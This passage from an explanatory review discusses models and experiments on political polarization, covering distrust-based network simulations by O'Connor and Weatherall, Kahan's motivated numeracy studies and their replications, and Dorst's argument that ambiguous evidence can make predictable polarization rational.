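Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.7 if it is the better action and 0.3 if it is the worse one. Jill's credence that B is better is 0.3, Ian's is 0.8, and Ian reports one success. Before his report, Jill's probability of a success was 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. Her credence would rise to 0.21 / 0.42, or 0.50, if she were certain of the success, and fall to 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.155, if she were certain of a failure. Their credences differ by 0.5, so with m = 1 her confidence in the report is 1 − 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.71. Her new credence is 0.50 × 0.71 + 0.155 × 0.29, or about 0.40.

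| m | Jill's confidence that Ian had a success | Her new credence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.30 (no change) |
| 3, if distrust can reverse the update | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The last row comes from a version of the model in which d × m can exceed 1. When it does, Jill treats Ian's report of a success as evidence that the trial failed, much as Ruth would if she thought Dan was right only 30% of the time.

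The two formulas simplify to a weighted average. If d × m is at most 1, Jill's new credence is (1 − d × m) times the credence she would have with full trust, plus d × m times her old credence. With m = 1, she moves halfway from 0.30 to 0.50.

Good evidence can widen the gap between two people even when it moves both of them towards the truth. Suppose m is 2 and Ian starts at 0.7 instead of 0.8. His success moves Jill from 0.30 to 0.34, but Ian trusts his own result completely, so he moves from 0.70 to about 0.84. The distance between them grows from 0.40 to just over 0.50, and Jill will now ignore him unless a run of failures brings him back towards her.

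### What happened in the simulations

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied the group size from 2 to 20 agents, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, and m from 0 to 3. Across all settings, about 50% of runs ended in polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth, and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. Every agent saw every result, so unequal access to information cannot explain the polarization.

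These percentages depend on the settings, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. They also count a run as polarized if even one agent holds out against the rest. Larger groups polarized slightly more often because they are more likely to contain such an agent.

A division is stable when some agents are almost certain that B is better, with credences above 0.99, and all the others favour A and are at such a distance d from them that d × m is at least 1. The agents who favour A then ignore every result for B and never try B themselves. When m is 1.1, only agents with a credence below about 0.08 can get stuck in this way, but when m is 2, nearly anyone who favours A can.

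When m is 1, d would also have to be 1, which never quite happens. Agents in these runs always reached agreement, but on average took two or three times as long as agents who trusted each other completely. Before they agreed, a group convinced of the truth could coexist for a long time with a group that distrusted it.

Polarization was rarer when B was much better than A, which made the evidence clearer, but at high levels of distrust it still occurred in almost every run. More distrust also left a larger share of agents with the wrong belief, because the sceptics had stopped trusting the people with evidence for B. In the version where distrust can reverse an update, the sceptics' credences fell below 0.01. Polarization was slightly more common in that version, and false beliefs usually were too.

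### Is it reasonable to distrust people who disagree with you?

O'Connor and Weatherall think there is something reasonable about their agents' rule of thumb, though they would not call it "rational with a capital 'R'". If your uncle says he has documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed, and he also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have good reason to doubt the documents. A scientist who accepted data from known quacks would be irresponsible. Some sources also mislead on purpose. In 1954, tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking.

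Discounting a report is also compatible with Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that a person who does not fully trust a piece of information can be a Bayesian who is unsure what process produced it. Suppose Jill thinks there is a 50% chance that Ian made up his result by tossing a coin. The probability that he reports a success is then 0.6 if B is better and 0.4 if it is worse, so her credence rises from 0.30 to about 0.39, almost the same credence as in the model with m = 1.

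It is harder to justify making the discount depend only on how far apart two people's credences are. One problem is that the order of the evidence then matters, as a reader points out in the comments on a blog post about the model, *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*. Suppose Jill and two colleagues all have a credence of 0.5, m is 1, and one colleague reports a success and the other a failure. The two results should cancel out. But if Jill hears about the success first, her credence rises to 0.7, so she trusts the second colleague less and ends at 0.54. If she hears about the failure first, she ends at 0.46.

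The post argues that the agents go wrong because their trust does not match how trustworthy people are. They assume that people who disagree with them produce misleading evidence, but everyone in the model reports honestly. This diagnosis seems right, and it means that the rule could do well where people often slant their reports towards what they already believe, as another commenter suggests.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, a rule that is better but harder to follow. If Ian's success rate with B matches everyone else's, Jill has no reason to doubt him, however far apart their credences are. This rule would fail if most sources shared the same bias, but it would let people identify a lone biased source, such as a tobacco committee, without rejecting everyone who disagrees with them.

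Even fully rational people might polarize. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reviews models in which Bayesians move apart on one question because they are also uncertain about another. But Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict must be irrational, no matter how much they trust different sources.

### How unrelated opinions line up

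Americans who doubt climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses few risks and that legalizing marijuana poses unacceptable ones, though these opinions have little to do with each other. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) show that distrust can produce this pattern even if the opinions have no deeper cause in common. A common explanation is that they do have one, and Weatherall and O'Connor accept that such causes may exist. The cognitive scientist George Lakoff, for example, argues that conservatives see government as a strict father and progressives see it as a nurturing parent.

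Their agents face two unrelated choices like the one between A and B, and they decide whom to trust by looking at both. The distance between two agents is now

d = √(difference on the first question² + difference on the second question²)

Suppose Jill's credence that a genetically modified crop is safe is 0.4 and Ian's is 0.6. If Jill judged him on crops alone, d would be 0.2, and with m = 1 she would discount his evidence by 20%. But if she also judges him on vaccines, which she is certain are dangerous and he is certain are safe, d is √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.02, so she ignores his evidence about the crop.

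In one set of simulations, half the agents were certain of one answer to the first question and half were certain of the opposite. When they also split over the second question, the new division followed the old one more closely than it would have if agents had judged each other on each question separately. The fixed beliefs could also stand for a social identity such as party or race. Which camp adopted which new belief varied by chance from run to run. On this account, a party can come to its position on a factual question by chance, depending on whom its supporters trusted when the question arose.

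Opinions also lined up when agents started with random credences on both questions, and when they considered three questions, though the effect was generally weaker with three. At high levels of distrust, the agents often split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, instead of two. Polarization was also more likely when agents judged each other on more questions, because they had more ways to be far apart. Stable polarization becomes possible once m exceeds about 0.71 with two questions, compared with 1 with one question.

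The blog post tested the three-question model independently with new code. In a run with 200 agents, some found the right answer to all three questions, while the others split into factions, each wrong about at least one. The code replaces the original trust formula with a plain weighted average. The original formulas reduce to the same average, so the run is a replication, although the code's author describes the change as a simplification.

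The results depend on how people combine their agreements and disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if agents judged each other only by the question on which they were closest, extra questions could never reduce trust and would often increase it. Neighbours who disagreed about vaccines but agreed about the local schools would then listen to each other about crops. Some evidence suggests that people do not reason this way about politics. In an experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, which Weatherall and O'Connor cite, people were less likely to trust someone with a good record on a non-political task if they thought that person did not share their political beliefs.

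### When people trust each other but seldom meet opponents

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents see their opponents' evidence and reject it. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates people who accept all the evidence they receive but may rarely meet anyone who disagrees with them.

In Stein and colleagues' model, each of 100 agents starts with a piece of evidence about which of two answers is correct. An average piece points to the right answer 59% of the time, so a sizeable minority of agents start out wrong. The agents then meet in pairs and pass on evidence, and the listener updates its credence by Bayes' rule. Stein and colleagues vary how many pieces an agent can pass on at each meeting and the level of homophily, the tendency to interact with similar others. At the highest level of homophily, an agent is more than 300 times as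 likely to meet someone whose credence differs from its own by 0.1 as someone whose credence differs by 0.5. With no homophily, the two are equally likely.

When agents could exchange a lot of evidence, nearly everyone found the right answer if homophily was low. If homophily was high, the group split into two opposed camps, and its beliefs were the least accurate of all. When agents could exchange only a little evidence, accuracy was moderate whatever the level of homophily.

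The losses fell mostly on agents who started out wrong. They tended to meet others who were wrong too, and the more evidence these pairs could exchange, the more misleading evidence they passed on. But communication rarely left the group worse off than before. Averaged over all settings, being able to exchange more evidence improved accuracy, though the benefit shrank as homophily rose.

Stein and colleagues describe the agents as honest and cooperative, with perfect information-processing abilities. The agents are honest and process each piece of evidence perfectly, but they select what they share and ignore how others selected what they receive. For example, an agent who is 80% confident in the wrong answer and can share ten pieces of evidence will choose her eight best pieces for it and her two best against it. If each piece is right 60% of the time, an undecided listener who takes them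 at face value will become about 92% confident in the wrong answer. A listener who knew how the agent had chosen the evidence would realise that the eight-to-two ratio mostly reflects the agent's opinion.

Stein and colleagues tested several changes to the model, including larger groups, agents who share only evidence that supports their own view, and agents who tend to reject information from the other group. The results stayed mostly the same, but were weaker when the initial evidence was more accurate, since it was then harder for a group to stay wrong. Stein and colleagues conclude that social media designers should consider limiting how much information users can exchange. But the most accurate groups in their simulations exchanged a lot of evidence and mixed freely, so bringing opponents into contact looks like the better remedy where it is possible.

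### Simulated humility

Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of your knowledge and being willing to revise your views when the evidence is good. In *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, Mahjabin and Baten (2025) simulate its effects on people who estimate a number and then see their neighbours' estimates. Each simulated person moves to a weighted average of their own estimate and their neighbours' average. Someone who guesses 100, sees an average of 60 and gives their own guess a weight of 0.75 would move to 90.

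Mahjabin and Baten took the starting estimates from four earlier experiments, with 1,837 participants and 60 questions in total. They created two versions of each network. In the humble version, agents responded more strongly to the quality of their neighbours' evidence and less strongly to whether those neighbours belonged to their own party. After two rounds of revision on political questions, the squared error of the group's average estimate was 12.6% lower in the humble networks, and Democrats' and Republicans' estimates were closer together. The agents' estimates also became more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging, but individual estimates improved enough to outweigh this.

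These gains follow largely from how Mahjabin and Baten define humility. The original participants never gave evidence for their guesses, so the simulation assigns each agent an artificial score for evidence quality, which tends to be higher when the agent's guess is more accurate. Humble agents respond more to this score, so they make better use of accurate neighbours. The simulation shows how much a group could gain if humility made people better judges of evidence, but it does not test whether humility does this. Mahjabin and Baten leave for future work the question of how to make many people humbler.

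### What the models can show about real publics

Weatherall and O'Connor call their work "how possibly" modelling, which means finding minimal conditions under which something could happen. Their simulations show that a dispute over facts can last without dishonesty, hidden evidence or reasoning biased in favour of one's own side. So a lasting dispute is not in itself proof that the other side is arguing in bad faith. But the simulations cannot show that distrust sustains any particular dispute, because identity-protective cognition could produce the same split.

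The models also don't show how strong distrust is in real life. The distrust that Braghieri and colleagues found between opponents is consistent with people giving their opponents' evidence less weight. But the model predicts permanent division only if some people ignore their opponents completely. If everyone always gives opponents a little weight, they eventually agree. This difference may not matter much in a policy debate that lasts ten years. When O'Connor and Weatherall tried a rule under which trust fell steeply as beliefs moved further apart but never reached zero, agreement took so long that the groups were effectively divided.

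Even the Lyme dispute fits the model imperfectly. In the model, the people who stay wrong refuse to try B. But if B is long-term antibiotic treatment and it does not help, as the trials found, the doctors who are wrong are those who keep trying it. Agents in the model trust their own results completely, so they would soon notice that B was failing and give it up. Real doctors may credit the antibiotics when patients recover for other reasons.

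Distrust may do more harm in politics than in medicine, because voters have fewer ways than doctors to check claims for themselves. A doctor who distrusts every colleague can still try a treatment on a few patients, but a voter cannot try out a voter ID law and has to rely on other people's reports about it.

Whether contact between opponents would help depends on which model is more accurate. In Stein and colleagues' simulations, people who mix freely tend to find the right answer. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, everyone already sees everyone else's evidence, so more contact would change nothing unless it increased trust. Braghieri and colleagues' results suggest that contact without trust is often not enough.

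O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group, such as independent researchers convened by the National Science Foundation, to review the evidence on Lyme disease. The model shows why this might work. With m = 2, Jill at 0.3 ignores a success reported by Ian at 0.8, but the same report from a panel at 0.6 would move her to 0.38. But if the panel found the evidence for B convincing, it would soon be as confident as Ian, and by her rule Jill would then ignore it too. For the review to persuade her, she would need a reason to trust the panel that did not depend on its agreeing with her.

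## Do people reason to protect their side, or from different starting points?

The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations had no stake in which action was better. People often have a stake in political questions because their friends and allies care what they believe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that disputes over facts last largely because of identity-protective cognition, in which people reason to protect their place in the group. Others think that opponents mostly reason in the same way and reach different conclusions because they start from different beliefs. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same behaviour.

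### Why an inaccurate belief can be worth keeping

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) compare two explanations for why Americans disagree about questions scientists can study, such as whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate. According to the "science comprehension thesis", the public lacks the knowledge and skill to follow the evidence and relies instead on quick, emotional judgements. According to the "identity-protective cognition thesis", people have enough skill, but conflict between groups stops them from using it to find the truth.

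Their argument for the second thesis compares what a person gains from being right with what she can lose by disagreeing with her group. One person's opinion on guns or climate change has almost no effect on policy. But where a group treats an opinion as a sign of membership, a person who disagrees can lose friends, trust and even work. Suppose the right gun policy would be worth $10,000 to Ruth, and her opinion has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the policy. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, which is too little to make up for even slight tension with her neighbours.

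If everyone makes the same calculation, they all end up with worse policies. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons" because, as in other such tragedies, individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. They think the problem is rare. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example, because no group treats the answer as a sign of membership.

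The argument assumes that Ruth considers only her own interests. If the right policy is worth $10,000 to each of a hundred million people and she cares about them all, she has a strong reason to be accurate. The argument also shows only that she has a reason to say what her neighbours believe. She could privately disagree, although sincere belief may be the easiest way to sound convincing.

### The skin-cream experiment

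To test the two theses, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The correct answer comes from comparing proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (83.6%) who did not, so the people who used it did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts, comparing 223 with the 75 users who got worse and comparing 223 with the 107 non-users who got better, would wrongly suggest that the cream works.

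A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. Two more groups saw the numbers in a table showing how many cities had a fall or rise in crime, among those that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and those that had not. The ban reduced crime in one version of this table and increased it in the other. Everyone also took a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average score was 3.7, and scores of seven to nine put a person in roughly the top tenth.

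Most people (59%) misread their table. When the table was about the skin cream, politics made no difference and numeracy helped a great deal, with 75% of the most numerate tenth answering correctly. When it was about the gun ban, only 57% of that tenth did. Liberal Democrats tended to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed that the ban increased crime.

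The science comprehension thesis predicts that this political gap should be smaller among people who are better with numbers, but it was larger. People with low numeracy (three correct answers on the numeracy test) were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted their side. Among people with high numeracy (seven correct answers), the gap was 45 points. The estimated difference between the two gaps, 20 points, has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could be quite small.

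The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer was welcome. When it was welcome, numeracy raised the chance of success by 21 points for conservative Republicans and 32 points for liberal Democrats. When it was unwelcome, the increases were only 3 and 11 points, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, the shortcuts suggest a wrong answer, which even numerate people accept if it favours their side. If it is bad news for their side, people look again, and the numerate ones discover the mistake.

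Kahan and colleagues were surprised by one result. They estimated that a person with average numeracy and politics in the middle of the sample was about 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed that the ban reduced it. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to fail. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table even when the answer does not favour their side, and might also explain some of the partisan gap.

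### Attempts to repeat it

Later experiments have repeatedly found that people read a table better when the correct answer suits their politics. They give much weaker support to the separate finding that this effect is stronger among more numerate people, which is what "motivated numeracy" usually refers to.

Early attempts to replicate the result succeeded. According to *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), Kahan and Peters got the same result from a new sample of 1,596 people, and Nurse and Grant found a similar one in Australia with a table about climate change.

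*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) was the first well-known study that failed to reproduce Kahan's result. It found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more strongly. Kahan objected that the study had tested only 55 people, few of them conservative, and that Ballarini and Sloman should not say they had "failed to replicate" his result. Sloman replied that each participant had completed several tasks, and that he had expected to see Kahan's pattern but found the opposite. Their emails appear in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, which agrees with Kahan about the wording and suggests that the new data may have been too noisy to show much. Kahan was right that such a small study could not overturn his own, but larger studies followed.

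Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, with a table about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants reduced radicalization. When the table showed that the stricter policy worked, egalitarian participants did worse at reading it and those who favoured hierarchy did better. The more numerate participants were neither more nor less polarized than the less numerate. However, the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and could afford fewer than half that number, so they might have missed a modest effect. Their numeracy test was also fairly easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which made it hard to identify the most numerate people.

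*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports an American experiment with 1,202 people, which used six problems at three levels of difficulty. People did better when the correct answer supported their political views, regardless of their numeracy or the problem's difficulty. More numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer supported their views. But by an oversight, one of the usual shortcuts led to the correct answer in every problem. The experiment was therefore a poor test of Kahan's explanation, which requires a shortcut that misleads people.

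Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) then ran a preregistered replication, recording their plan before collecting data so that they could not choose the analysis to suit the results. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the replication, call it a high-powered study that did not reproduce Kahan's finding, but another team counts the replication's results as mixed.

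Strömbäck and colleagues' own experiment, with about 1,200 Swedes, suggests that the topic matters. People who saw themselves as "Swedes" rather than "world citizens" were 14 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that crime fell after refugees arrived. People who put equality before free choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that gender quotas hurt companies' results. Numeracy reduced the bias about refugees and increased the bias about quotas. Giving people only 45 seconds to answer made no difference to either bias, though it should have weakened a bias that came from careful reasoning and strengthened one that came from gut feeling.

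Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) is probably the most thorough test so far. Kahan and Peters had blamed earlier failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They put Kahan's numbers in tables about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

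People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the result was the opposite of his. The political gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Of the other independent attempts to replicate Kahan's finding that Stagnaro and colleagues list, one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. More recently, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people judged invented studies in line with their attitudes, but was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed this.

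So being good with numbers probably does not make people more partisan in general, though it may on some topics. The evidence that people favour their own side is much stronger. But the gap in Stagnaro and colleagues' larger and more varied test was far smaller than the 25- and 45-point gaps that made the original experiment famous.

### Is selective checking a bias?

Even if Kahan's original finding were secure, it might not show motivated reasoning. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstruct the process that is supposed to produce the finding, and conclude that people's preferences motivate them to reason but do not bias the reasoning itself. Suppose a numerate Democrat's first impression is that a gun ban increased crime. She dislikes this, so she works out the proportions and correctly finds that the ban reduced crime. Her dislike made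 her do the calculation but did not distort it. A Democrat who accepts a welcome first impression has not twisted any evidence either, but has stopped reasoning too early.

This is a fair point about a single case, but checking selectively can still distort a person's beliefs over time. Suppose Ruth reads 20 studies, of which 10 support her view and 10 oppose it. At first she misreads three from each group, so her tally is still 10 to 10. She then checks only the 10 that seem to oppose her, finds that three of them actually support her, and corrects those. Her tally is now 13 to 7, even though she did every calculation correctly. To avoid this, she would have to check the studies that seem to support her just as carefully, or remember that she hadn't checked them and trust them less.

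### The same data from different beliefs

A deeper problem is that people's prior beliefs could produce the partisan gap even if nobody wanted to protect their group. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection to the claim that skilled reasoners are more biased. As Stagnaro and colleagues summarise it, people who score higher on reasoning tests might rely more on what they already believe about a topic, rather than on what suits their identity.

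Suppose Dan's general knowledge leads him to think there is a 75% chance that a study of a gun ban would show a fall in crime. He glances at a table and gets the impression that crime rose, but he knows that his impressions of such tables are right only 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, his credence that the table really shows a fall is

0.75 × 0.4 / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67.

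So he should answer that crime fell. If Ruth starts at 25% and gets the same impression, her confidence that the table shows a fall drops to about 18%, and she should answer that crime rose. They give opposite answers, each in line with their own politics, even though neither cares what anyone thinks of them. They would agree about the skin cream, where they have no relevant knowledge.

People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers asked. Baker and colleagues point to evidence that people struggle to separate what a data set implies from what is true, all things considered. Someone who has read a lot about guns might reasonably believe that bans reduce crime, even after seeing one table that suggests they don't, and report that belief when asked what the table shows.

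The simplest version of this account predicts that numeracy should narrow the gap. If Dan's impressions were right 95% of the time, his credence that the table showed a fall would drop to about 14%, and he would answer correctly. This prediction fits Stagnaro and colleagues' results for gun control better than it fits Kahan's. Explaining Kahan's results requires the further assumption that numerate people hold firmer beliefs about politics, perhaps because they have read more. If Dan had started out 97% sure of a fall instead of 75%, he would still have answered that crime fell, even with impressions that accurate.

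Researchers can randomly assign which table a person sees, but not which party they belong to, and Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs about guns as well as in their loyalties. The usual solution is to measure prior beliefs and adjust for them statistically. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, people were 6 points more likely to answer correctly if the answer fitted their prior beliefs, and a further 8 points more likely if it fitted their political identity. This is some of the best evidence that identity matters apart from prior beliefs. But surveys measure beliefs only roughly, so part of the 8 points could still come from differences in prior beliefs that the questions missed.

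Strömbäck and colleagues report a finding by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand that people who did better on a test of analytical thinking revised their beliefs more like an unbiased Bayesian would.

Both accounts can be true of the same person. Dan's belief about gun bans may be a reasonable summary of what he has read, while his group decided what he read and whom he believed. Protecting an identity could then have shaped his starting point, even if he now reasons fairly from it.

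### Do people mean their answers?

Both accounts assume that people say what they believe. Some survey answers may be closer to cheering, as when a football fan shouts that his team is the best in the world without expecting anyone to take it literally. If so, surveys exaggerate how far apart the two sides are on the facts.

To test whether people reason to protect their side, researchers pay them for correct answers. If a partisan knows a fact that is awkward for their side but would rather not admit it, a small payment may change their answer. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which payments or appeals to accuracy reduced partisan bias when people recalled facts or interpreted written information.

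Khanna and Sood (2018), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, separate what people learn from what they report. They paid people to report unwelcome facts accurately, but offered the money only after people had seen the data, when it could affect mainly what they were willing to say. They conclude that people sometimes give a welcome answer they know is wrong, and that they show little bias when they recall the data. But the same people, when paid, became more biased in judging whether the source was credible. Khanna and Sood call this the "whack-a-mole nature" of bias, because people who have to admit what a study found can still dismiss the study.

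In May 2021, Chung and colleagues asked 3,050 Americans whether a table showed that mask mandates increased or reduced COVID-19 cases. They offered two-thirds of the participants $1 for the correct answer, and announced this before people saw the table so that the payment could also make them read more carefully. The payment did not make people more accurate overall. Among unpaid participants, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was 4 points for less numerate people and 15 points for more numerate people, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among paid participants, the gaps were about −1 and 9 points, a statistically significant difference.

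That result seems to give Kahan some support, since numerate people were more partisan even with money at stake. But when people took the numeracy test before seeing the table, they were no more accurate if the table suited their politics than if it didn't. In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues also found that payment reduced the bias of conservatives and less numerate liberals but increased that of more numerate liberals. Payment can also fail because the task is hard, since a dollar gives people a reason to be honest about what they know but does not teach them to compare proportions.

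Cheering also cannot fully explain the original skin-cream experiment. Kahan and colleagues point out that if people had just ticked the answer that favoured their side, less numerate partisans would have done as well as more numerate ones whenever that answer was correct. The less numerate partisans did much worse, so at least some participants were trying to read the table. The payment studies suggest that cheering inflates partisan gaps on questions of known fact, but they do not show that opponents secretly agree.

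### Why a Bayesian cannot predict which way they will move

The philosopher Kevin Dorst also thinks much polarization comes from reasonable people responding to evidence, but he argues that ordinary Bayesian models cannot explain it. He bases this argument on what people can foresee about their own opinions.

Take the audit from the start of this report, before Ruth learned the result. Her credence that the county had a serious fraud problem was 0.6. By her own estimates, there was a 54% chance of a clean audit, which would lower her credence to about 0.33, and a 46% chance that the auditors would find something wrong, which would raise it to about 0.91. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is

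0.54 × 0.33 + 0.46 × 0.91, or about 0.60.

This is exactly where she started, apart from rounding, and it would be so whatever numbers she used. In general, for any claim q,

P(q) equals the average of the credences in q she might have after the evidence, weighted by how probable she thinks each is.

Philosophers call this principle Reflection, and it is also known as the conservation of expected evidence. If Ruth expected the audit to lower her credence on average, she would already have a reason to lower it. She can expect the audit to change her credence, even by a lot, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower her credence on average.

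This limits what Bayesian learning can explain. The audit moved Ruth and Dan in the same direction because they agreed on how strong the evidence was. Two Bayesians can move apart if they also disagree about something else, such as what causes what. Suppose Ruth and Dan want to know whether crime will rise next year. Ruth thinks that arrests reflect how much crime there is, while Dan thinks that they take criminals off the streets. New figures will show that arrests have either risen or fallen, and both think the two results are equally likely:

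| | Before the figures | If arrests rose | If arrests fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's credence that crime will rise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dan's credence that crime will rise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If arrests rose, the same figures move them from 0.2 apart to 0.6 apart, and both have reasoned correctly. The models reviewed in *Bayesian Polarization* work in a broadly similar way. But neither Ruth nor Dan could have known beforehand that they would move apart, because a fall in arrests would have moved each of them the other way. According to Dorst, someone who already knows what the evidence will be can predict that two such people will polarize, but the two people themselves cannot.

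Dorst thinks real people regularly predict how their own opinions will change. Before opening two books on his shelf, he knew that Steven Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Thomas Piketty's would make him less so. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on the facts. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict his future opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence about whether the distinction was real.

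Political opinions can also change predictably. Dorst went to a liberal university in a liberal city, while some of his childhood friends stayed in conservative towns. He says any of them could have predicted, when they parted, how their opinions about guns would diverge. If predictable change is always irrational, his own opinions are as suspect as theirs. He would then have to say either that guns make people less safe but he is irrational to think so, which is incoherent, or that only his friends were irrational, which he finds hard to believe.

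A defender of the standard view can accept the examples but reject the conclusion. Once at Oxford, Cohen knew that he would probably have found the opposite arguments convincing at Harvard. A good Bayesian would therefore have given Oxford's arguments less weight. On this view, predictable polarization is common because people seldom make this adjustment, though they should.

### Ambiguous evidence

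Dorst's alternative depends on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that should leave a person unsure how confident it ought to make them. He illustrates this with a word puzzle in which you see letters with gaps, such as FR__L, and judge whether any English word fits. If you think of "frail", you know that one does. If you think of nothing, you can't tell whether there is no word or you missed it. Dorst thinks you should then stay close to your original 50% confidence that a word fits.

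The obvious objection is that failing to find a word is evidence that there isn't one. Suppose half of all puzzles have a solution, and Ruth solves half of those. In 100 puzzles, she finds a word in 25 and misses one in 25, and the other 50 have none. A word exists in 25 of the 75 puzzles where she finds nothing, so her credence in those cases should be about 0.33. Her average credence is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.50, which is where she started, so it doesn't move in a predictable direction. If she stayed at 0.5 whenever she found nothing, her average would rise to about 0.63, but she would be overconfident that a word exists, and someone who knew the odds could win money from her.

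That calculation treats the 75 unsolved puzzles as if they were all alike to her. They need not be. When a word does fit, the letters may look faintly promising, and she may be unsure whether to trust the feeling. With invented numbers, her reasonable credences could be as follows:

| Puzzle | How often | Credence that a word fits |
|---|---|---|
| A word fits, and she finds it | 25% | 1.00 |
| A word fits, and she misses it | 25% | 0.67 |
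| No word fits | 50% | 0.33 |

In every row she has moved from 0.5 towards the truth, so she is better off for having looked. But her average credence is now 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.58. She could have predicted before she started that looking would, on average, make her more confident that words fit.

Dorst proves that updates of this kind are possible when evidence can be ambiguous. A person can expect them to make her more accurate, and no bookmaker could use them to sell her a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. Yet they violate Reflection, because she can expect them to move her credence in a particular direction. The proof requires that a rational person can be unsure whether she has responded rationally, which standard Bayesian models rule out. In the table, if Ruth knew for certain that 0.67 was the right credence, she could work out that she was in the second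 row and that a word fitted.

Small shifts like this can add up to a serious disagreement. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times out of sight. After each toss, Ruth gets a puzzle that has a solution only if the coin landed heads, and Dan gets one that has a solution only if it landed tails. Ruth's average credence in heads rises to about 0.58, while Dan's falls to about 0.42. If they treat the tosses as independent, Ruth will be more than 90% confident that most were heads, and Dan will be just as confident that most were tails. At least one of them is wrong, even though each puzzle was more likely to inform them than mislead them.

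The objection is stronger here because Ruth knows that the coin is fair and that her puzzles reveal heads more easily than tails. When her credences add up to 58 heads, she can tell that they are probably too high, even if she cannot tell which ones to lower. This correction is much harder in politics, because nobody knows in advance what share of the good arguments each side has. Dorst's account is therefore more convincing for political opinions than for coins. But people who know they look for only one kind of evidence still have a reason to be less confident, even if they cannot say by how much.

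Dorst's account also offers another explanation for selective checking. A flaw in a study, like a missing word, is clear once you find it, but failing to find one tells you little. Dorst argues that people's prior beliefs can make flaws easier to recognise in arguments against their view than in arguments for it. Scrutinising opposing arguments may then be the best way to learn something on each occasion, even though doing so year after year predictably hardens people's opinions. This would produce much the same behaviour as identity-protective cognition, without involving group loyalty. Dorst thinks persuasion can work similarly, because an advocate can make the evidence for one side clear and leave the evidence for the other ambiguous.

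### What each account recommends

If people are protecting their identities, teaching them more science will not end the dispute, because they have no reason to use it impartially. Kahan and colleagues also reject handing decisions to politically insulated experts. They want to prevent answers to factual questions from becoming signs of group membership, and to break that link where it already exists. They argue that ordinary people are good at working out who knows what, as long as the answer does not also signal whose side they are on.

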